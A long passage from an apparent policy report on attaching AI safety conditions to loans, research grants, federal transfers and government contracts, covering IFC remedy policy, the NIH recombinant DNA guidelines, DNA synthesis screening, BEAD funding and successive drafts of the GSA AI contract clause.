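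The *IFC/MIGA Interim Approach to Remedial Action* (2025) leaves the main responsibility for remedial action with the client. IFC will use its influence to get the client to act, and may pay for fact-finding, technical help or community projects such as a job training centre. Any contribution it makes is "voluntary" and does not admit that it has a duty to contribute. The policy does not rule out direct compensation, but IFC and MIGA warn that paying it could expose them to legal claims and discourage clients from meeting their own obligations.

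The second of these concerns is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The UN human rights office thinks IFC may have overstated it, arguing that a lender that accepts some responsibility for harm has more reason to make its clients behave (OHCHR, 2023). Both effects are plausible, since compensation from IFC might make a power company less careful and IFC more careful. IFC could limit the first effect by paying residents promptly and then recovering the money from the company, if the loan agreement gave it that right.

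The policy has had little time to show results. The Bank Information Center's *Will IFC's Remedy Framework and Responsible Exit Principles Deliver for Communities?* called it a potential step forward but reported no change yet in IFC's practice. An early test concerns Cambodian communities that a hydropower dam forced to resettle. In 2024 the CAO found that IFC had not adequately checked ABBank, a Vietnamese bank linked to the project, before investing in it. IFC's board has since approved an action plan, according to DevelopmentAid's *IFC reforms due diligence rules after Cambodia hydropower accountability probe*. IFC made the investment in 2010, so any remedy will come well over a decade later.

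### Loans that ask governments to change policy

The World Bank has also used loans to change government policy. From the 1980s, it made many loans conditional on reforms such as cutting subsidies or selling state companies. An AI safety condition would be similar if it required a government to pass an AI law or set up a regulator.

Tony Killick, a British development economist, reviewed the experience of 21 countries in *Aid and the Political Economy of Policy Change* (1998). He concluded that governments mostly carried out the reforms they already wanted, and that lenders seldom punished them for failing to deliver the rest. Lenders had budgets to spend and relationships to protect, so their threat to withhold money was not very credible.

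David Dollar and Jakob Svensson tested a similar idea statistically in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), using 220 reform programmes supported by the World Bank. Domestic political factors, such as whether the government was elected and how long it had held power, helped predict which programmes succeeded. The factors under the Bank's control, including the number of conditions and staff time, made no difference once Dollar and Svensson accounted for politics. This suggests that a lender should choose governments that want to reform instead of trying to buy reform from those that do not.

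These results may be too pessimistic for loans to companies, whose compliance can be easier to check. A government can pass a law to satisfy a lender and then neglect to enforce it, and the lender may take years to notice, whereas an inspector can see in an afternoon whether a dye factory has a treatment plant. An AI system falls in between, because a hospital can easily show that it has installed one but needs careful testing to show that the system is safe.

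Borrowers may also be able to get money elsewhere. Diego Hernandez's *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017) covers 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and finds that the World Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to its loans to countries that China was also assisting. In the earlier inequality, China's money made the World Bank's worth less to the borrower, and the Bank seems to have responded by asking for less. Hernandez counted conditions but did not measure their effects. If Killick was right that governments ignored many conditions, losing some would have done little harm.

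Lending to companies shows signs of the same problem. The CAO notes that the Performance Standards often go beyond national law, and that businesses may avoid borrowing from a bank that applies them when its local competitors do not. *Environmental risk management and financial performance in the banking industry* found that banks in developed countries did more funding after adopting the Equator Principles, while those in developing countries did less. Customers leaving for less demanding banks could explain the difference, though the study does not establish this.

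### What development banks require of AI projects

No development bank appears to make its loans conditional on meeting an AI safety standard. The banks' general rules apply to AI projects as to any other. IFC can require the owner of a data centre to manage its water use, treat construction workers fairly and resettle displaced people properly. It could perhaps stretch its standards on risk management and community health to cover a medical AI system that endangered patients. But these standards do not specify how to test a model or how many errors are acceptable. Guarini Global's *Digitalization as Development* argues that digital technologies pose problems for IFC's whole approach to assessing risk and providing remedy.

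The banks' publications on AI do not fill the gap. The handbook by Graf and colleagues helps investors judge whether a country has the data, energy and skills for AI to succeed there. They write that it does not cover AI risks comprehensively and refer readers to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). That report discusses how developing countries can manage the risks, but it is research and does not bind borrowers. The Inter-American Development Bank promotes responsible AI through its fAIr LAC initiative, which offers guidance and self-assessment tools.

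Some institutions have written AI rules for their own staff. The Green Climate Fund's *GCF Approach to Responsible AI* (2026) requires a named person to review AI outputs before anyone uses them in a decision, and forbids staff to base a funding decision on AI alone. A lender could reasonably ask for similar rules at a hospital that borrows money to install AI.

IFC could add such a requirement, because it is revising its standards for the first time since 2012. AI has so far had little or no place in the discussion. IFC's review page, updated in September 2026, mentions "complex emerging" risks but not AI. In April, IFC (2026) summarised civil society groups' requests under headings such as climate, biodiversity, mining, disability and indigenous peoples. AI was not among them. *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?*, published by the Bank Information Center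 in August, lists seven priorities, and AI is not one of them.

There is still time to ask IFC to cover AI in its revised standards. IFC's *Sustainability Framework Update* (2025) scheduled the public consultation for April 2026 to March 2028, but IFC now expects it to begin in January 2027, with two rounds of comments on a draft. If the consultation takes the full two years first planned, the new standards will not be ready until around the end of 2028. The present standards have lasted 14 years, so if the revision leaves out AI, the gap could last for many years.

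### A covenant for a hospital triage system

Take a private hospital group that borrows $20 million, including $2 million for an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The most dangerous error is under-triage, in which the system tells a seriously ill patient to wait. A covenant might read as follows, with figures that doctors and statisticians would need to settle for the hospital concerned:

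1. **Test before use.** An independent evaluator approved by the lender will test the exact version to be installed on past cases from the borrower's own hospitals. The system must under-triage fewer than 5% of seriously ill patients, and no more than the hospitals' nurses do now. The evaluator will report results separately by age, sex and language.
2. **Human control.** A nurse will see every patient and may overrule the system. The system may not send a patient home.
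3. **Updates.** The borrower will not install a new version until it has passed the same test. Its contract with the supplier must require 30 days' notice of any change.
4. **Monitoring.** The borrower will send the lender under-triage figures every month and report any death or serious injury in which the system may have played a part within 72 hours. The lender may inspect the records and visit without notice.
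5. **Suspension.** If under-triage exceeds 5% for two months running, the borrower will stop using the system until it passes a new test. It will keep enough trained staff to work without it.
6. **Payment.** The lender will pay 30% of the $2 million after the test, 40% after six months of satisfactory use and 30% after a year. Using an untested version is a default on the whole loan.
7. **Complaints and remedy.** The borrower will tell patients that it uses the system and how to complain to the hospital or the lender. It will keep $200,000 in a separate account to compensate patients whom the system harms.

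The size of the test matters as much as the threshold. If the evaluator tests the system on 200 seriously ill patients and it under-triages six, the measured rate is 3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be above 6%, so the result does not show that the system meets the 5% limit. With 30 errors in 1,000 patients, the measured rate is the same, but the plausible maximum falls to about 4%. A small hospital may not have 1,000 suitable records, so several hospitals would have to pool theirs. Monthly figures will be even less certain, and the lender might do better to judge them over a longer period.

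Clause 6 addresses the problem the CAO found with early payment by requiring the hospital to pass the test before it gets any money for the system. It also makes the whole $20 million loan depend on a $2 million purchase. That gives the hospital a strong reason to comply, but the lender might hesitate to call in a loan to a hospital that a city needs. A threat to withhold the next payment for the system would be more credible, though the penalty is smaller.

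### Who would have to comply

A covenant like this binds the hospital, which is a deployer. Most borrowers that use AI will be deployers too. The *World Development Report* advises developing countries that they do not need to build the largest models but should adapt AI to their own languages and institutions. The loans are therefore likely to go to hospitals, banks, schools and ministries that buy a system from someone else.

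The hospital can pass some of the requirements on to its supplier. Borrowers choose their own suppliers and sign the contracts, while development banks review the process, according to the Council of Europe Development Bank's *Key Findings MDBs Procurement Policy Frameworks* (2025). A supplier that sells mainly to hospitals would probably agree to testing and to giving notice of updates. But if its product is built on a frontier developer's general model, that developer would have little reason to delay an update for one supplier in one country. The supplier's best option may be to keep using the old version, while the developer still offers it, until the new one has been tested.

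Frontier developers raise money from investors and large technology companies and do not need development bank loans, so a development bank can do little about the risk that a new model helps someone make a biological weapon. It may have slightly more influence through data centres, which IFC already finances. A loan to build one could require the owner to carry out the customer identity checks that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud companies, though a developer that objected could rent elsewhere.

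A covenant can still do a lot. Patients can die because a triage system does not work in their language, even if the underlying model is otherwise safe, and the hospital is well placed to check for this problem.

### The sovereignty objection

Borrowing countries have long complained that development banks impose their own rules in place of national ones. Getzel and Humphrey (2024), in *Streamlining MDB environmental, social and procurement safeguards while maintaining high standards*, acknowledge that this raises questions of sovereignty and that the banks' safeguards can add cost, delay and bureaucracy. If the rules covered AI, a government could also object that richer countries hold most of the votes at the World Bank, and that many hospitals in those countries can buy AI systems without asking a foreign lender. Delay may also lead to deaths if the AI system works better than an overstretched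 emergency department.

One reply is that nobody has to take the loan, and that the condition applies only to the project it pays for. This reply is most convincing when the borrower has other lenders to choose from, but such a borrower can also most easily avoid the condition by borrowing elsewhere. A country with no other lender will probably comply, and has the strongest grounds for saying that it had no real choice.

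A better reply is that the patients did not negotiate the loan and usually cannot tell whether the hospital has tested its software. A public lender that pays for the system shares some responsibility for how it affects them, even if their government would have allowed the system. That justifies insisting on a safe result, but not on the bank's own procedure for reaching it. If the national health regulator has already tested the system on local patients, the bank could accept the regulator's approval. If the country has no regulator able to do this, the bank could pay for the test and let local doctors choose the cases.

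## Research grants, public computing and federal transfers

A loan covenant may let a development bank demand early repayment if the borrower breaks a promise. A research funder does not expect a grant to be repaid, so its main threat is to refuse the next application, though it can also stop paying a grant partway through and sometimes recover money a university misspent. A research university applies for grants every year, so it has much more to lose from being shut out than a company that may borrow once to build a dye works and never need the lender again.

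### The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to another's. Some feared that the altered microbes might cause disease. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a voluntary moratorium on the riskiest experiments. Two years later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for doing recombinant DNA research safely. The alternatives it considered included taking no action, refusing to fund any recombinant DNA experiments, and judging each project individually (NIH, 1976).

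Despite their name, the guidelines are binding on researchers who take NIH money. Training slides from the University of Oregon explain that compliance is a condition of NIH funding for this research, and that NIH can suspend or terminate the funding if researchers break the guidelines.

If a university receives any NIH money for recombinant DNA research, all its researchers must follow the guidelines, even if their own projects have no NIH funding, according to an NIH brochure. A biologist funded by a charity must therefore comply if a colleague has an NIH grant for recombinant DNA research. She can't avoid the rules by changing funders, and the university can avoid them only by giving up NIH money for the field.

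Each institution must also have a biosafety committee, which reviews the experiments and checks that researchers follow the guidelines. It needs at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution. Through these committees, NIH gets inspectors who know the laboratories, at little cost. Most committee members work for the university whose grants are at stake, which could tempt them to overlook problems. But a careless laboratory can endanger everyone else's funding, so its colleagues have a reason to stop it.

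Private companies with no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines, but a later NIH notice reports that many federal agencies and private organisations, in the United States and abroad, had "elected to follow" them. The 1994 edition of the guidelines (Federal Register, 1994) has a section on voluntary compliance. NIH's statement gives no count, so it doesn't show what share of companies complied or how carefully.

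Companies probably had several reasons to follow the NIH guidelines. In 1977 Congress considered bills that would have regulated private laboratories too, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for all researchers there. A company that already followed them could argue that it needed no further regulation. Companies also hired scientists who had learned the rules at university. After an accident, a company that had ignored the guidelines would have found it hard to defend itself in court. Compliance later became easier, because most experiments proved safer than feared and NIH relaxed the requirements. The grant condition made following the guidelines normal practice, but the threat of legislation was probably a major reason companies adopted them too.

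NIH now plans to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk research. Compliance would still be a condition of funding. According to NIH's (2026) summary of the changes, each institution would have to give a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and last four years. The public comment period closed on 19 October.

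### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the DNA for them. Careful companies compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. This matters for AI safety because a model that helps someone design a pathogen is much less dangerous if that person cannot obtain the DNA.

The US government first recommended that suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA in 2010, as a voluntary practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tied screening to federal research funding. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) gave agencies 180 days to require funding recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. OSTP expected that other research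 funders might adopt the same requirement.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days after the order, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to OSTP that it was still unclear whether a new one existed, and asked for an answer by 17 July (Ossoff 2026). The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. A university that had set up new purchasing rules in 2024 spent a year and a half not knowing what the government would require next.

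The new policy is considerably stricter. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that, to qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screening service that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The earlier system relied mainly on suppliers' own attestations, but the health department will now keep a public list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

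A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, as it can under the NIH guidelines. Suppose a university receives $300 million a year in federal research money, and one laboratory could save $500 by using an unlisted supplier. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a year's funding would cost the university an expected $3,000. The laboratory would keep the saving and bear little of the risk, so the university may need to block such purchases centrally.

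The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal life-science money. A supplier that serves customers with and without this funding may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that serves only customers without it has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law covering every supplier. It reports that major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market, which would mean they no longer had to compete with suppliers that skip screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may also screen in order to have access to the US market.

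*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes several biosecurity experts from a report in *Science* who welcomed the policy but doubted that it would be enough. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that a terrorist could order fragments shorter than 50 base pairs from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money to do its part. Without that money, the list of qualified suppliers could be late or unreliable, and buyers would have no better source to use.

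### Public money for AI research

Conditions on AI grants are much weaker. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, asks applicants whose projects involve AI to complete an ethics self-assessment covering matters such as discrimination and human oversight. The grant agreement requires ethical conduct, and the European Commission can reduce the grant if the researchers breach this requirement. The standard terms of UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder, cover research ethics, misconduct and security. Neither funder requires models to reach a particular score in a safety test.

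The United States opened a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers free computing, in January 2024. Its first call favoured projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This supported safety research, but favouring a topic does not require every project to follow a standard. A closer US example is a federal policy on high-risk life-science research, which calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research. But the policy governs biology, so an AI laboratory that does no biology could train a dangerous model without being subject to it.

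A funder could copy the NIH guidelines more directly. Any university that accepted a public AI grant would have to apply a safety standard to all its AI research, including work that companies sponsor, and a local committee would check that it did. The NIH guidelines could match each kind of experiment to particular laboratory precautions, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement on which precautions make a given model safe, so it would be hard to decide what the committee should check for.

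Public computing may be a better place to start, since researchers use it over weeks or months. The operator of a public supercomputer can suspend a project as soon as it finds a breach, without having to recover money. It could also require tests for dangerous capabilities before researchers publish a model's weights. Once the project has finished, though, the operator can withhold only future access. Conditions on grants or public computing would have little effect on frontier developers, which train their models on private computers and need neither research grants nor development bank loans.

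Funders can also pay people to test whether published safety claims are true. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for adversarial verification. Teams would compete for grants by explaining how they would try to refute a prominent claim. A funder with a $20 million safety budget would spend $1–2 million this way, enough for 10 to 20 checks at $100,000 each.

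Navaie's reason is that AI companies gain little from inviting hostile checks if their competitors do not. He examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could plausibly be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding himself. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations, so the problem seems to be more a lack of outside testing than researchers hiding their doubts.

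The proposal would improve detection more than compliance. A team with a grant still needs access to the model, and a company that takes no public money can refuse to give that access. Funders could make their own grantees agree in advance to cooperate. Navaie suggests sharing sensitive material privately with vetted checkers instead of publishing it.

### Highway money and the drinking age

Governments also put conditions on money they give to other governments. In 1984 the US Congress decided to withhold some federal highway money from any state where people under 21 could buy alcohol. These states would lose 5% in the year starting in October 1986 and 10% in each year after that. By July 1988 every state had a minimum age of 21.

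States moved quickly partly because complying took only one law, which federal officials could check by reading it. States had little doubt that officials would withhold the money, since Congress had already ordered them to. But many states already had a drinking age of 21, and campaigners against drunk driving were pressing the others, so some would probably have raised it without the threat. Killick found with World Bank loans that it is easier to pay a government to do what it already partly wants to do. Changing the legal age also did not guarantee that bars would enforce it.

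South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued over a federal law that withheld 5% of some highway grants from states with a drinking age below 21. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the condition by seven votes to two and set limits on what Congress can attach to its grants. The spending must serve the general welfare, and Congress must state the condition clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting. The condition must be related to the purpose of the money, and it cannot require a state to do something unconstitutional. The Court thought the drinking age was closely enough related to safe roads. It added that an offer could be coercive enough to amount to compulsion, but found that the threat of losing 5% of these grants did not go that far.

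The Court found that a condition had crossed that line in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had threatened to withhold all of a state's funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, if the state refused to expand it. Seven justices held that this was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the highway money had been less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget, while the Medicaid money was more than 10% of a typical state's. The federal government could still withhold the expansion money from states that refused, and many states initially declined to expand Medicaid.

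### Broadband money and state AI laws

The Trump administration is using the same method to discourage states from regulating AI. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme has $42.45 billion to extend internet access, about half of which is left over after states have paid for the networks they planned. An executive order of December 2025 directs the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the leftover money, as far as federal law allows.

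Commerce decides which laws are onerous. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*, its list must at least include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, or that may force developers to disclose information in breach of the Constitution. Commerce could list safety laws such as California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, if it decided that the disclosures violated free speech. The order also tells agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants, requiring states to agree not to enforce existing AI laws while they receive the money, according to ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*.

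The order's legal position is unsettled. Congress created the programme without mentioning state AI laws, so the administration has to find authority in the existing statute. According to Lawfare, the administration's implicit theory is that the statute lets officials judge whether a state's plan for the money is in the public interest, and that they may consider the state's AI policy when they do. A state could reply that this is far from the clear statement that *Dole* requires. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* reports two further doubts, about whether the condition is related closely enough to broadband and whether it coerces the states. The order tries to address the first doubt by directing Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws undermine the broadband networks.

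Coercion looks like the weaker objection. Missouri has about $900 million in one-time money at stake, which is under 2% of the roughly $50 billion it spends in a year. That is a larger share than South Dakota stood to lose but well below the Medicaid figure.

The administration has been slow to say how the condition will work. The order gave it 90 days to issue a notice, so the notice was due in March 2026. In June the official in charge, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September her agency released part of the remaining $21 billion for places that still lacked service, but told states that further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). At the end of that month states were still waiting to learn how they could use all the money (Keith,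 *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

The threat has still had some effect. By April, some Missouri lawmakers were reluctant to proceed with an AI bill because they feared losing the $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Even a one-in-ten chance of losing it would give the bill an expected cost of $90 million. The vagueness may have helped the administration, since lawmakers who cannot tell which AI laws count as onerous may avoid passing any.

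Other states may accept the money and dispute the conditions later. Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reports that California accepted $1.4 billion from the programme in November while disputing separate conditions that could undercut its telecoms laws. Those laws include net neutrality, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. If a state can keep both the funding and its laws, the conditions will have cost it little more than legal fees.

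## Government contracts for AI

Governments give grants to universities and highway money to states, but they are customers of the companies that sell them AI. A government can choose another supplier, write terms into the contract and stop paying if the company breaks them. But public buyers also need products that work, and a safety condition can make buying them slower and more expensive.

### Setting a standard during a purchase

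An agency that wants a chatbot to answer questions about disability benefits can decide who may bid before it looks at any product. It might accept only companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, much as the Pentagon requires some contractors to hold a cybersecurity certification. Eligibility rules are easy to check, but the agency learns little about the chatbot from a certificate that covers the company.

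The technical specification describes the product itself. The agency could require the product to answer at least 95% of 1,000 test questions correctly and to refer any user who mentions suicide to a human. It would reject a bid that did not meet these requirements, however low the price.

Award criteria let an agency score bids on safety as well as price, but a safer, more expensive product wins only if safety has enough weight. Suppose company A bids $8 million and scores 60 out of 100 for safety, while company B bids $10 million and scores 90. The agency gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and scores the other in proportion, so B gets 80. If safety counts for 20% of the total and price for the rest, A wins by 92 points to 82. B wins only if safety counts for more than 40%.

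Contract clauses set duties that continue after the award, such as reporting incidents. These duties matter more for AI than for office furniture because the supplier may replace the model several times before the contract ends. A flow-down clause makes the contractor put the same duties into its agreements with subcontractors. Agencies often need one because they buy from a reseller or software company that gets its model from a frontier developer with no government contract.

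Finally, the agency can suspend or terminate the contract. Suppliers will take this threat seriously only if the agency has a replacement or can manage without the product.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells federal agencies how to buy and use AI. Its April 2025 memo M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets benefits, before using it, and to assess its likely effects. In a purchasing memo issued the same month, M-25-22, OMB tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". OMB's December guidance on that order requires more documentation and disclosure from contractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

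OMB's instructions bind agencies and not companies. A developer has to do something different only when an agency puts the requirement into its contract.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from. The best known is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers and prices. In 2026 GSA wrote a standard clause on AI, GSAR 552.239-7001, which it intends to use across its government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Changing this clause can therefore change what many agencies ask of their suppliers.

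GSA issued the first draft on 6 March, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered every contract for AI capabilities and prohibited foreign AI systems and components. Contractors had to report security incidents within 72 hours and summarize the steps an AI system took to answer a question. They also had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles, which required systems to be truthful and nonpartisan.

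The March draft would also have weakened developers' own safety rules. It gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing a task because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". It did not require developers to retrain their models, so a refusal learned in training could have remained. But a developer whose usage policy banned mass surveillance could not have relied on that policy to turn down a federal agency's request. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began with a very similar demand, as background to the draft.

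After strong objections from industry, GSA published a much narrower draft in June. Crowell & Moring report that it limited the government's licence to the work described in the contract and protected contractors' trade secrets. It also required GSA to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for breach of the unbiased AI principles. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still thought the flow-down duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

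GSA received more than 75 comments on this draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's argument that a developer that publishes its weights has no relationship with the government and cannot comply with duties in a contract it never signed. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, objected to being held responsible for models it does not control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Each objection was reasonable given the company's own position, but if GSA had accepted both in full, nobody would have been responsible for an open-weight model running on a contractor's platform.

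The final text came out at the end of September, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes its scope and definitions in more detail. The main changes across the three versions were these:

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
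| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must maximise use of US models | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules down for fully open models |
| Unbiased AI principles | Commercial efforts to follow them | Contractors must ensure that models follow them | Mostly removed; reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
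| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system after termination | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, and only after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the order |

A model is "fully open" if its developer publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. The exception therefore does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights, including many of the best Chinese models.

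Flow-down duties now apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. This largely met Nvidia's objection, since a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may never see the data. The main contractor must still use its "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but it may be unable to fix a dangerous flaw that the developer could remove by retraining.

### What the final clause requires on safety

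The contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases its bias, or makes it less truthful. The government may test the model automatically for safety, truthfulness, bias and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend its use at any time. According to Wiley's summary, the contractor must also report a material violation of the clause itself within 72 hours.

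These provisions give the government information and a way to act on it, but they set no minimum safety score, so officials decide what is safe enough. In the earlier inequality, testing raises the chance of detecting a problem, and an unrestricted right to suspend makes it easier to withhold the benefit. But a company that does not know which results would lead to suspension cannot easily work out how to avoid it.

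The seven-day rule also depends on how people interpret "material". Suppose a model refuses 98% of requests to write malicious software, and its next version refuses 93%. The contractor could describe this as a drop of five percentage points. An agency could reply that the model now helps with 7% of the requests instead of 2%, more than three times as many. As with the hospital triage system, the test would have to be large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

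Seven days' notice may come too late, since an agency could use the weaker version before hearing about the change. The March draft went further by requiring contractors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies evaluate a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days if it was a major version and 15 if it was minor. With a month to compare both versions, an agency could run its own tests and refuse the upgrade. The draft's seven-day period for reporting weaker guardrails began when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that did little testing would have less to report.

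Most of what industry got removed had little to do with preventing serious harm. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the cuts to the unbiased AI principles showed how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the shorter clause left officials less room to use it politically. The clause still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that an administration could define that phrase however it wanted.

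GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it in new contracts immediately and had to from 19 October. They can also choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to put the clause into the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, but it is unclear whether it kept to that date. Even if it did, it is too early to tell whether agencies will test models or suspend any.

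### Who would do the testing

Few agencies employ people who can design a test of whether a model will help someone write malicious software. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, has such people, and GSA has an agreement to work with it on evaluation. If CAISI designs a test, GSA can use it for many purchases. A small agency would otherwise have to hire its own experts or rely on the supplier's results.

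Under the agreement, CAISI can help GSA learn how a model behaves, but GSA and the agencies still decide whether to buy it. They could commit themselves to a pass mark by publishing it before companies bid. Officials would then find it harder to excuse a popular product that fell short, and suppliers would know what score they needed. GSA could keep the exact questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them.

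### The European model clauses

Public buyers in the European Union can use model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. One set is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who receives welfare benefits, and a lighter set is for other systems. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers attach them to an ordinary contract that covers matters such as price and liability.

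The high-risk clauses closely follow the AI Act. Suppliers must run a risk management process, document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible and meet agreed levels of accuracy and robustness. Buyers can audit compliance. The US clause is mainly about protecting government data and finding out when a model changes, while the European clauses focus more on how the supplier builds and documents the system before delivery.

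The parties to the contract have to settle many of the details themselves, including how accurate the system must be. A city buying software to detect benefit fraud would need to decide what share of honest claimants the software may flag. If it checks 100,000 honest claimants and flags 1% of them, 1,000 people face an investigation. At 0.1%, the number is 100. A city with good statisticians can choose a figure and test it on local cases, but one without them may accept the figure the supplier proposes.

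### Whether buyers should regulate AI

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, argues in *Digital Technologies and Public Procurement* (2024) that governments should not rely on buyers to regulate AI. When the law offers only broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, somebody has to turn them into requirements that a supplier can meet. Governments often leave this to procurement officials, who know how to run a fair competition but may know little about AI.

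These officials then depend on vendors to explain what is possible, which standards to use and what counts as evidence, so companies that are supposed to be regulated can help write their own rules. The officials also have a conflict of interest, because their organisation wants the system and has promised savings or better services. An official who stops the purchase on safety grounds creates a problem for colleagues, while the people a bad system would harm usually have no part in the decision.

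Sanchez-Graells would have an independent authority set mandatory requirements for AI in the public sector and decide whether public bodies could go ahead with a system. Because the authority would not need the system itself, it could refuse more easily than the body that wanted it. It could also hire specialists for the whole public sector, so a small town would not need the expertise of a national ministry.

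The history of the GSA clause gives his argument some support. Suppliers heavily influenced the text, and some warned that they might pursue government work outside GSA if they disliked the terms. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, agencies had also come to depend on promotional prices, which makes it harder for them to switch. But suppliers did not get everything they wanted, since the final clause gives the government a broader right to suspend use than either draft. Civil liberties groups also commented, asking for some of the same cuts as the suppliers.

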